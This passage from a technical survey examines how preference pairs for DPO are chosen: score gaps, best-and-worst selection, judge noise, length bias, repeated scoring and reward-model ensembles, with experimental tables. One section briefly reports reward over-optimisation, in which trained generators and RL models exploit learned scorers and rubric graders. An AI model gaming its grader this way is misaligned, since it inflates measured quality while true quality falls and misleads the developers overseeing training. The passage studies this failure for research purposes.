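If the teachers agree, the push is zero. If they disagree, it moves the student toward the better teacher's answer. Now suppose the points follow a standard normal distribution in every dimension, and let $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ be the teachers' vectors, scaled to length 1. The average push is

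$$\frac{\theta_c-\theta_r}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the correct vector, also of length 1, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between it and the teachers' vectors. The component of the push along $\theta^*$ is then $(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. It is positive whenever $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$, however poor both teachers are, and it grows with the gap between them. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the teachers classify only 60% and 53% of points correctly, but the component is still positive.

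The rest of the push comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it does harm if it reinforces mistakes the student already makes. Geng and colleagues show that such reinforcement is unlikely for most pairs of teachers when there are many dimensions, so a student can improve if training stops before the mistakes build up. This is reassuring when the teachers are unrelated to the student, but in self-rewarding training the student and the scorer are the same model and presumably share many mistakes, so improvement is much less certain.

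### How wide the gap needs to be

Geng and colleagues tested whether more contrast is better, using all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu 3's gains grew with the average score gap between the paired models up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Label noise could explain part of that curve. When two models have similar average scores, the smaller one often gives the better response, so a rule that always prefers the larger model mislabels more of their pairs. As the gap widens, label errors become rarer and the contrast between responses grows, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

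Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion or the 14-billion one made Tülu 3 worse. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this hurts when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then discourages good behaviour. The same effect may have contributed to the poor result for the 15 largest models in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment.

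The 0.55-point threshold can't be applied directly to other datasets, because studies measure the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues' random pairs had an average gap of 0.96, but this doesn't show that they had enough contrast. In those pairs the judge always put the higher-scored response first, so every gap was positive or zero. Geng and colleagues averaged over pairs in which the smaller model sometimes scored higher, so some of their gaps were negative. Two equally good models would therefore show a positive average gap by Melikidze and colleagues' measure and no gap by Geng and colleagues'.

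In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the point of saturation depends on the subject tested. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on reasoning about maths problems. The rejected solutions always came from the same small model, while the chosen ones came from progressively stronger models. An outside judge rated how well the steps of each solution followed from one another, and the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on its 5-point scale. As the gap widened, performance on maths barely changed, but performance on science and programming, which the training data didn't cover, kept rising.

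Lee and colleagues also built pairs from one model's solutions based on whether the final answers were right. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the maths score from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Surprisingly, the model also improved a little when the incorrect solution was chosen and the correct one rejected in every pair.

Judged by final answers, every label in that last set was wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the answer. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why preferring solutions with wrong answers would help, unless those solutions contained better reasoning on average, which seems unlikely. The gains may come partly from something all the sets shared, such as practice on solutions in a familiar style. The scores for the four sets Lee and colleagues tested were within 1.1 points of each other,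 so they don't show that wrong labels are harmless, and Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs did lower performance.

Gaps can also vary greatly between individual pairs from the same two models. When Lee and colleagues kept only the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps, out of 16,500, the trained model did about as well as with the full set. On hard maths problems, the scores were within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Lee and colleagues compared these subsets with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so the model may have done as well partly because it didn't need all 16,500 pairs.

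### Using the responses in the middle

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with an image generator in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. The generator produced its own training images, four per prompt, but an outside reward model scored them. Four images can form six pairs. DPO worked best and fastest on the pair with the largest score gap, worst on the pair with the smallest gap, and in between on all six pairs.

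The researchers blame noise and illustrate it with four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Only the first clearly differs from the others. Half of the six possible pairs compare nearly tied images, and DPO gives those pairs the same weight as the rest. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't check any labels against human judgments. Nearly tied pairs would also teach the model little even if every label were correct.

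They then found something that did better than the largest-gap pairs. Instead of forming pairs, they gave each image a weight:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the image's score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all images for that prompt. Training makes images with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. In the example, the weights are 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64. The three weak images have similar weights, so a small scoring error that changes their order has little effect on training. Discarding the middle responses is therefore one way to handle unreliable comparisons, but it may waste information that a method with access to the scores could use.

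### When random pairs do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training and learns from them straight away. Their method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain. Among the candidate pairs for those prompts, it then picked the ones with the widest gap in implicit reward. They compared these pairs with randomly selected ones, and a separate judge labelled both sets.

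The selected pairs did not consistently improve win rate across four models with up to 7 billion parameters. This held for weak judges and for models from the GPT-5 family. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

This apparently poor result for wide gaps comes from a different setup than best-and-worst selection. Oh and colleagues chose the pairs using the model's own implicit rewards but took the labels from an outside judge. A wide gap in one scorer's ratings makes the other scorer's label more reliable only to the extent that the two agree. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so the gap can't help then. Oh and colleagues also favored uncertain prompts when choosing pairs, so the effect of the gap alone isn't visible.

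They suggest instead that a capable model's responses already contain enough useful variety for random pairs to work well. That could be true of their models, and it fits the finding that preference tuning tolerates a fair amount of noise. It's harder to reconcile with the large gains over random pairs that Melikidze and colleagues found, though they selected from a far more varied pool and had a much stronger basis for selection.

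Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless, random pairs sometimes ruined its general abilities. With one judge, random pairs lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. Selected pairs raised its accuracy by 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

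## Where choosing extremes stops helping

Drawing more responses per prompt widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and in the model with normally distributed errors it also makes the labels steadily more accurate. In practice, however, the trained model can stop improving or get worse. The causes include pairs that are too easy to tell apart, rare scoring mistakes that become concentrated among the highest and lowest scores, and biases that grow with the gap.

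### Too many responses

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pools of up to 400 responses per prompt. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3 and Mistral, each in the developer's instruction-tuned version and in a version that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, an outside reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers, and DPO trained the model on the highest-scored against the lowest-scored. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 23.75% and changed as follows:

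| Responses per prompt | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 42.01% |

Of the four models, only this one did clearly worse with 200 responses than with five. With 40 times as many responses, the two versions that Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned themselves hardly changed, and the instruction-tuned Mistral rose only from 30.96% to 33.49%.

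To find out which end of the pool was causing the trouble, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 200 scores for each prompt. They then picked out seven responses: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so with four starting models they trained 84 models in all. These are the win rates (in %) for the instruction-tuned Llama:

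| Rejected response | Chosen: $\mu-2\sigma$ | $\mu-\sigma$ | $\mu$ | $\mu+\sigma$ | $\mu+2\sigma$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.42 | 32.22 | 37.72 | 39.20 | 42.63 | 43.11 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | | 29.58 | 38.79 | 44.94 | 48.18 | 48.12 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | | | 31.34 | 43.71 | 47.73 | 47.79 |
| $\mu$ | | | | 36.00 | 47.81 | 47.69 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | | | 34.63 | 38.14 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | | | 25.94 |

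Narrow gaps did badly even between two high-scoring responses. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.63%.

The problem with best-and-worst selection was its use of the lowest-scored response. Replacing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ barely changed the win rate (42.63% against 43.11%), but replacing the lowest-scored response with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ raised it to 48.12%. This second replacement raised the other three models' win rates by 2.3, 3.7 and 0.7 points.

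Xiao and colleagues recommend $\mu-2\sigma$ for the rejected response, but for this model anything from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ worked about equally well, and better than the lowest-scoring response. If scores follow a normal distribution, only four or five of 200 responses fall below $\mu-2\sigma$, so replacing the worst response with roughly the fifth-worst gained five points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change. Perhaps the last few responses are often broken, for example cut off or repeating themselves, but this is a guess.

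As a fix, Xiao and colleagues propose taking the best response from the whole pool as the chosen one and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. As the pool grows, the chosen response improves and the rejected one doesn't become more extreme. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. In a normal distribution it averages only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but the table suggests that this is just as good. With this rule, all four models generally improved as the pool grew from five to 200, although the instruction-tuned Llama dropped slightly between 100 and 200.

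Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, and the training loss supports this explanation. Larger pools lowered the loss without raising the win rate, and among the six datasets whose chosen response was the highest-scored one, the loss was lowest when the rejected response was the lowest-scored one. If wrong labels had been the main problem, the loss would probably have been higher, because contradictory labels are hard to fit. The runs also went through the data only once, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual mistakes. More likely, the model quickly learned to recognise terrible responses, which didn't help it tell a good response from a very good one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, similarly say that rejecting the least likely response often produces trivially easy pairs.

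Xiao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which is less convincing. In a large pool of $n$ responses, the expected gap between the highest and lowest score is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They put this gap into DPO's loss and conclude that the loss flattens out as $n$ grows. But DPO's loss uses implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. The gap is also too small to flatten the loss for one of their example prompts, where ArmoRM's scores have a standard deviation of 0.0042. The formula then gives a gap of 0.027 for 200 responses. The sigmoid of that is 0.507, and the loss flattens only as the sigmoid approaches 1.

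A correct version of the argument would be based on how well the model already separates the two responses. Once the model has an implicit reward gap of 4 in favour of the chosen response, the pair's weight is below 2%, and easy pairs reach that gap early in training. This explains why training might stop helping, but not why more extreme pairs would make the model worse. Xiao and colleagues didn't check the labels with a second judge, so scoring errors may have played some part.

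### Rare large errors

Real scorers sometimes make very large errors, which the normal model assumes almost never happen. Suppose that 5% of responses get a large false bonus, perhaps for confidently claiming to have double-checked the answer. A pool of four contains at least one such response 19% of the time, and a pool of 64 does 96% of the time. If the bonus is large enough, one of these responses is chosen as the best.

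When the judge overrates an ordinary response and it is chosen as the best, the label is still usually correct, because the rejected response is the lowest-scored of the rest and an ordinary response usually beats a bad one. If the judge made no other errors, a pool of 64 with one overrated response would give a wrong label only when that response was the worst of the 64.

The labels are much worse if errors occur at both ends of the scores. Suppose another 5% of responses get a large false penalty, for example because unusual formatting confuses the judge. A pool of 64 contains both kinds of error 93% of the time. Both responses in the pair are then of ordinary quality, so the label is no better than chance.

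The table gives approximate label accuracy when the judge also makes ordinary random errors as large as the variation in quality ($s=1$). These values hold if the false bonuses and penalties are far larger than any other difference, vary widely in size and are unrelated to quality.

| Responses (N) | No large errors | 5% false bonuses | 5% bonuses and 5% penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 70% |
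| 4 | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| 8 | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 16 | 99% | 90% | 76% |
| 64 | over 99% | 91% | 53% |

When the only errors are false bonuses, accuracy levels off at around 90%, but the real difference in quality within each pair is only about half what it would otherwise be. With both kinds of error, accuracy peaks at around eight responses and then falls almost to chance.

The experiment with 21 pairings can't rule out such errors. Replacing the highest-scored response with the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ made no difference, but that response is roughly the fifth-highest of 200, and if 5% of the 200 were overrated, it would probably be overrated too.

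Choosing the extremes of a large pool is a mild form of reward over-optimisation, which means pushing a score so hard that true quality stops rising with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, and newer scorers have the same weakness. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes an extreme case from engine design, in which a generator with no limits on its outputs produced designs that a learned scorer rated 0.9999 for feasibility, though only 1.8% were feasible. The paper also cites 2026 work on reinforcement learning with rubrics, in which models increasingly exploited the grader as training went on. Picking from 64 ordinary responses puts much less pressure on the score than either of these, but the mechanism is the same.

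When choosing extremes stops helping, developers can choose from a smaller pool of responses. They can also read a sample of the top-scored and bottom-scored responses, because selection concentrates the scorer's worst mistakes there. A few dozen pairs should be enough to reveal an error that affects a large share of the labels.

### Biases that grow with the gap

Selection can't remove a systematic error either. It pulls apart everything that affects the score, including features that shouldn't. Suppose a judge's score depends partly on length:

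$$\text{score}=q+bL+e$$

Here $L$ is the response's length, measured like quality on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $b$ is the strength of the bias. Assume that length, quality and random error are all normally distributed and independent. If two responses have a score gap of $G$, the expected differences between them are

$$\text{in quality: }\frac{G}{1+b^2+s^2}\qquad\text{in length: }\frac{bG}{1+b^2+s^2}$$

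Both differences grow in proportion to $G$, so the length difference is always $b$ times the quality difference, whatever the size of the pool. With $b=0.5$ and $s=1$, the chosen response is better, and longer, this often:

| Responses (N) | Chosen response is better | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 61% |
| 4 | 87% | 69% |
| 16 | 98% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99% | 88% |

With 64 responses, hardly any labels are wrong, but the longer response is preferred in nearly nine out of ten pairs. A developer who checked only label accuracy would think the data were excellent. A model trained on them with DPO could still learn that longer is better, much as the model in the section-heading experiment learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

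Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they labelled a model's own responses by implicit reward. With 16 responses per prompt, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, the dataset the model had originally learned its preferences from, the average difference was close to zero.

Their method, DICE, subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward $\hat r$ before choosing the pair:

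$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length in characters and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. To choose $\alpha$, Chen and colleagues tried random values, rebuilt the pairs for each, and kept the value that brought the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses closest to zero. This takes little compute because it reuses the same implicit rewards and doesn't require training a model for each value. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, the best value was 0.023, which made the chosen responses on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

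They tested the penalty by training Zephyr for one round on its own pairs, without the original preference data that the full method mixes in. Before this round, Zephyr's win rate was 10.71%, or 12.69% when corrected for length.

| Length penalty | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| $\alpha=0.023$ | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
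| $\alpha=0.046$ | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |

The length-corrected win rate rose by 6.2 points with the length penalty but only 0.6 points without it, so nearly all the benefit of training on self-generated labels depended on correcting the bias toward longer responses. Doubling the penalty removed most of the gain and pushed the uncorrected win rate below its starting value, presumably because the model had learned to leave out useful material.

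The correction assumes that good responses are, on average, no longer than bad ones, so it will mislabel some pairs where thorough answers really are better. It also works only for features that a developer has thought to measure. A bias toward confident phrasing, for example, would grow with the size of the pool too, but it wouldn't show up in character counts. Chen and colleagues found that even with the correction, the model didn't keep improving beyond three rounds.

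### Whether close pairs are worth keeping

Best-and-worst selection discards every close pair, which some researchers think are the most valuable. A model can learn a lot from a correctly labeled pair if it can't tell the two responses apart, but little if it already prefers the better one by a wide margin.

Yang and colleagues found evidence for this in the experiment where a Llama 3 model wrote eight responses per prompt. For each prompt, they picked one pair by its gap in implicit reward and then had PairRM, the outside reward model, label it. Training on the pairs with the smallest gap produced better models than training on random pairs, and training on the pairs with the widest gap produced worse ones. This held whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the results. In a second test, they took a random pair for each of 20,000 prompts and ranked the pairs by gap. Training on the 15,000 pairs with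 the narrowest gaps worked better than training on all 20,000.

This seems to contradict DICE, which used the widest gaps in implicit reward and worked well on a similar model. The choice of reference model may explain part of the difference. DICE made the current model the new reference at the start of each round, so every pair began with a gap of zero in the loss and a weight of 0.5. Yang and colleagues kept the original reference throughout, so a pair with a wide gap began training with that gap already in the loss. At a gap of 2.2, for example, the pair's weight was 0.10 if PairRM agreed with the model and 0.90 if it disagreed. PairRM disagreed on 37% of the widest-gap pairs. At these weights, those pairs would account for more than 80% of the total weight, and some of their labels were surely PairRM's mistakes.

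Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also favour close pairs, but they select them from datasets that already have labels. They use an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model to calculate the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. These include pairs with negative values, where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

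Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and called the pairs with the highest loss difficult. A Mistral model trained on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback had a length-corrected win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO on all the data. For a Llama 3 model, the rates were 24.9% and 18.2%. Uncorrected win rates rose even more, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses.

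The two groups measure almost the same thing. The DPO loss on a pair falls as the difference in implicit reward, $d$, rises, so the pairs with the highest loss are those with the lowest $d$. The groups used different models to calculate these values, but apart from that, Qi and colleagues keep the kind of pair that Gao and colleagues delete.

Gao and colleagues attribute their result to model size, arguing that difficult pairs involve distinctions too subtle for a small model to learn. In their tests with Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. But model size doesn't easily explain why the two studies differ. Qi and colleagues' difficult pairs worked well for a DPO model with 8 billion parameters, about the same size as the models in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, and for a reward model with only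 2 billion.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation, since a pair can have a low $d$ because it's subtle or because its label is wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs. It didn't help, and they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. However, reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 35% were wrong, reversing them all would make 65% wrong. In a better test, they corrected only the labels that ArmoRM disagreed with, which raised the length-corrected win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. Unless ArmoRM missed most of the mistakes, wrong labels explain only a small part of the harm. They probably explain some of it, since difficult pairs did less damage in a smaller dataset with more carefully checked labels.

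Qi and colleagues' results also hint that some of the most difficult pairs have wrong labels. A reward model trained on the lowest 10% of SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, scored 70.6% on RewardBench, but one trained on only the lowest 5% scored 62.8%. Many labels in the lowest 5% may be wrong, since these are the labels that disagree most strongly with the selecting model. Too little data is unlikely to explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%.

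The share of data that each group kept may matter more. Qi and colleagues included Gao and colleagues' method in their comparison, but limited it to 10% of the data. The table shows length-corrected win rates after they trained Tülu 3 with DPO on each selection:

| Dataset | Qi and colleagues' difficult 10% | Random 10% | Gao and colleagues' method, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
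| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Gao and colleagues' method never beat random selection in this test, but the test may not be a fair one. Gao and colleagues had kept half the data in their own experiments, and they warn that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as using a reward model's uncertainty, which isn't part of the original procedure.

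Most of the findings would make sense if the pairs in the middle of the ranking were the most useful, with trivial pairs at one end and a mixture of subtle and mislabelled pairs at the other. But the difficult 10% did better than a random 10% on all four datasets, which is harder to explain this way. The advantage was only 0.9 to 1.3 points, though. The random 10% also did about as well as the full data on two datasets and better on one, so these datasets seem to contain far more pairs than the model needed.

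For self-made pairs, it matters more who supplies the label. In all three studies, the labels came from outside the model in training. Consider a pair of responses that the model scores almost equally, so that the pair's weight is about 0.5. If an outside judge labels such pairs with 95% accuracy, the average push toward the better response is about $0.5\times(0.95-0.05)=0.45$. The model's own implicit reward is much less accurate, and on the closest pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiment it agreed with PairRM only 55% of the time. At that accuracy, the average push is about 0.05, one-ninth as large. Close pairs may well be the most informative for a developer who has a judge more accurate than the model, but a model that labels its own close pairs trains mostly on labels that are little better than chance.

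### A good ranking can produce poor pairs

Even an accurate scorer can produce poor pairs if its score combines several qualities. Picking the best response depends only on the top of the ranking, but a preference pair also needs a rejected response from further down. Two scoring rules can agree on the best response and still disagree about which one to reject.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with a small Qwen model that wrote engine designs. A good design had to be feasible and have the right mass, and a learned scorer rated each of these separately. They combined the two scores by multiplying the feasibility score by a weight $w$ and adding the mass score. Tuning $w$ to pick the best single design out of 16 gave $w=0.005$. On one set of designs, this rule achieved 88% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, while weighting the two scores equally ($w=1$) achieved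 10%. A two-step rule that first discarded designs unlikely to be feasible, then ranked the rest by mass, achieved 92%.

They then built 4,000 preference pairs with each rule and trained the same model on each set with DPO. The middle columns show how much better the chosen designs were than the rejected ones on each quality. The last column shows how often the two-step rule picked a good design from the trained model's 16 attempts.

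| Rule for building pairs | Difference in feasibility | Difference in mass error | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6% |
| $w=0.005$ | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1% |
| $w=0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77.0% |
| Two-step rule | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8% |

The weight that was nearly the best at picking designs was the worst of the four at building training pairs. Its pairs differed a lot in mass but hardly at all in feasibility, so DPO could learn little about feasibility from them. Equal weights had the opposite problem. The two rules that worked shared only 15% of their pairs, but both produced pairs that differed clearly in both mass and feasibility.

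Cieślak and Łubiński preregistered a test of choosing the weight that balances the differences, using a task that involved writing programs to process heart recordings. This method failed to match the two-step rule for any of the three models they tried. For Phi, the only model for which they consider the comparison informative, it reached 52.3%, against 71.5% for the two-step rule. The weight tuned for picking a single response did fine on this task, probably because it produced mostly the same pairs as the two-step rule (about 80% for Phi).

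Self-rewarding training could have the same problem, because Yuan and colleagues' judging prompt also adds up points for several qualities, from relevance to expert-level writing. If the lowest-scored response to each prompt usually misses the point of the question, the pairs will mostly teach relevance. The model would then learn little about what separates a decent answer from an expert one, even if every label were correct.

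## Averaging scores and checking agreement

Best-and-worst selection leaves the judge's scores unchanged and looks for a pair that can be ranked from them. A developer can also collect several scores for each response. Averaging them reduces random error, and comparing them may show which labels to distrust. Both uses require errors that differ between scores, so the source of the extra scores matters.

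### How to spend sixteen scorings

If a judge scores a response $k$ times, the average is

$$\bar s(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j(y)$$

The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of $k$ errors has variance $ks^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, which leaves $s^2/k$. Averaging four scorings therefore halves the standard deviation of the random error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Averaging does not change the systematic error $b(y)$.

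Averaging competes with best-and-worst selection for the same money, because each repeat scoring could have gone to a new response instead. Suppose a developer can afford 16 scorings per prompt, and the random error in a single score varies as much as quality does ($s=1$). The earlier formulas still hold once $s/\sqrt{k}$ replaces $s$, and the chosen response has an expected quality of

$$\frac{R}{2\sqrt{1+s^2/k}}$$

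| Responses | Scorings of each | Right order at the average gap | Right order, averaged over all gaps | Expected quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 99.4% | 99% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 99.8% | 99% | 1.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 99.8% | 97% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 8 | 98.8% | 89% | 0.53 |

At this noise level, adding new responses helps more than scoring the same ones again. Scoring 16 responses once is more accurate than scoring four responses four times, because a pool of four sometimes contains only responses of similar quality. A calculation that uses only the average gap misses those cases and slightly favors the pool of four. The larger pool also gives a clearly better chosen response, at 1.25 standard deviations above a typical one instead of 0.92.

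With a much noisier judge, a little averaging helps. If $s$ is 3.5, scoring 16 responses once gives the right order 76% of the time and a chosen response with an expected quality of 0.49. Scoring eight responses twice gives 79% and 0.53, and scoring four responses four times gives 78% and 0.51. These differences are small, and they were calculated as if all of the error were random. The estimate of 3.5 came from GPT-5's correlation with reference ratings, so it includes errors that GPT-5 would repeat each time it scored a response.

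The comparison also leaves out two advantages of repeat scoring. Generating four responses takes less compute than generating sixteen, and averages tie less often than single scores, since three scorings on a scale from 0 to 5 allow 16 different averages instead of six scores. A developer could also score every response once and then rescore only the few at the top and bottom, where the largest overestimates and underestimates are concentrated.

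### Taking the median

Some pipelines take the median of repeated scores. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about images. They gave each question its own checklist, and a judge scored each response against it three times, giving every item 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers took the median for each item, multiplied it by the item's importance and added up the results.

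The median is a good choice if the judge occasionally makes a large mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly gives an item 0 instead of 1 on 10% of scorings, independently each time. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the mean falls to 0.67 but the median is still 1. The median is wrong only when at least two of the three scores are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. When errors are normally distributed, though, the median of three scores is less precise than the mean. Its error has a standard deviation of $0.67s$, compared with $0.58s$ for the mean of three and $0.71s$ for the mean of two.

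Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and built pairs in which the chosen response satisfied nearly all the essential items, the rejected one had a definite flaw, and their total scores differed by at least a set amount. They kept up to four of these pairs, taking those with the largest score gaps. DPO on these pairs raised a Qwen model's average on three visual benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, while pairs based only on whether the final answer was right lowered it to 75.8. They didn't test the pipeline without the repeated scoring, so the median's contribution is unknown.

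They did test choosing the pairs with the widest gaps, but on a different benchmark. This scored 61.0, compared with 60.8 for random qualifying pairs and 60.0 for the pairs with the narrowest gaps. Choosing the widest gaps may have added little there because the rules had already removed the doubtful pairs.

### When scorers share errors

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging requires several different models. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two scorers' errors on the same response. The error in the average of $k$ scorers then has variance

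$$\frac{s^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)$$

With $\rho=0$, the variance is $s^2/k$ again. As $k$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho s^2$. Averaging $k$ scorers reduces the variance as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$.

Two studies measured how strongly the errors of prompted judges are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, the formula gives a limit of 4.9, however many similar judges are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

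Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong answer key. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because in about half of the unanimous mistakes in the nine-judge study, the judges called something a contradiction when it wasn't, which looks like a shared bias.

Using different models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Errors are presumably even more correlated when a single judge scores repeatedly, because its persistent errors affect every score.

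### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first studied reward-model ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued from experiments with synthetic preference labels that ensembles were effective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human labels and reached a more cautious conclusion.

One study pretrained T5 models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data. That gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary validation pairs, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

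Reward models with the same benchmark accuracy can choose very different best and worst responses, which is a risk for best-and-worst selection. Other models also gave one model's top-ranked response a lower score than that model did. The drop was smaller when the models shared a pretraining run, which suggests that they had inherited some of the same errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the models in groups of five. Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with only different fine-tuning seeds. Neither kind removed errors that all the members shared, such as rating a long, unhelpful reply highly. Models trained against the ensembles still learned to write overlong summaries when rewarded for summary quality, and overly short ones when rewarded for factual accuracy.

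The rule for combining the scores also matters. Reward models trained on pairs learn only the differences between scores, so each model's scores for a prompt can all include the same arbitrary constant. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 10 and 9, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Taking the lower score for each response gives A a 0 and B a 1, so B wins. If the second model added 20 to both scores, the lower scores would be 10 and 9, and A would win. The mean doesn't have this problem, since a constant shifts both averages equally. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed it for other rules by training the models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

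Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some versions in which the members share most of their parameters and others that average the parameters of several models into one. Sharing parameters saves compute, but it also makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

### Finding wrong labels by vote

Researchers can also use several reward models to check existing labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons. Its labels are noisy too, and crowd workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

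The team trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged the result over the ten models to get the "preference strength". This was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average even though they had been trained to score the chosen one higher.

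To find out whether the models were right, the team had GPT-4 label pairs that the models hadn't trained on:

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the human label |
|---|---|
| Highest preference strength | 95.6% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest (most negative) strength | 16.4% |

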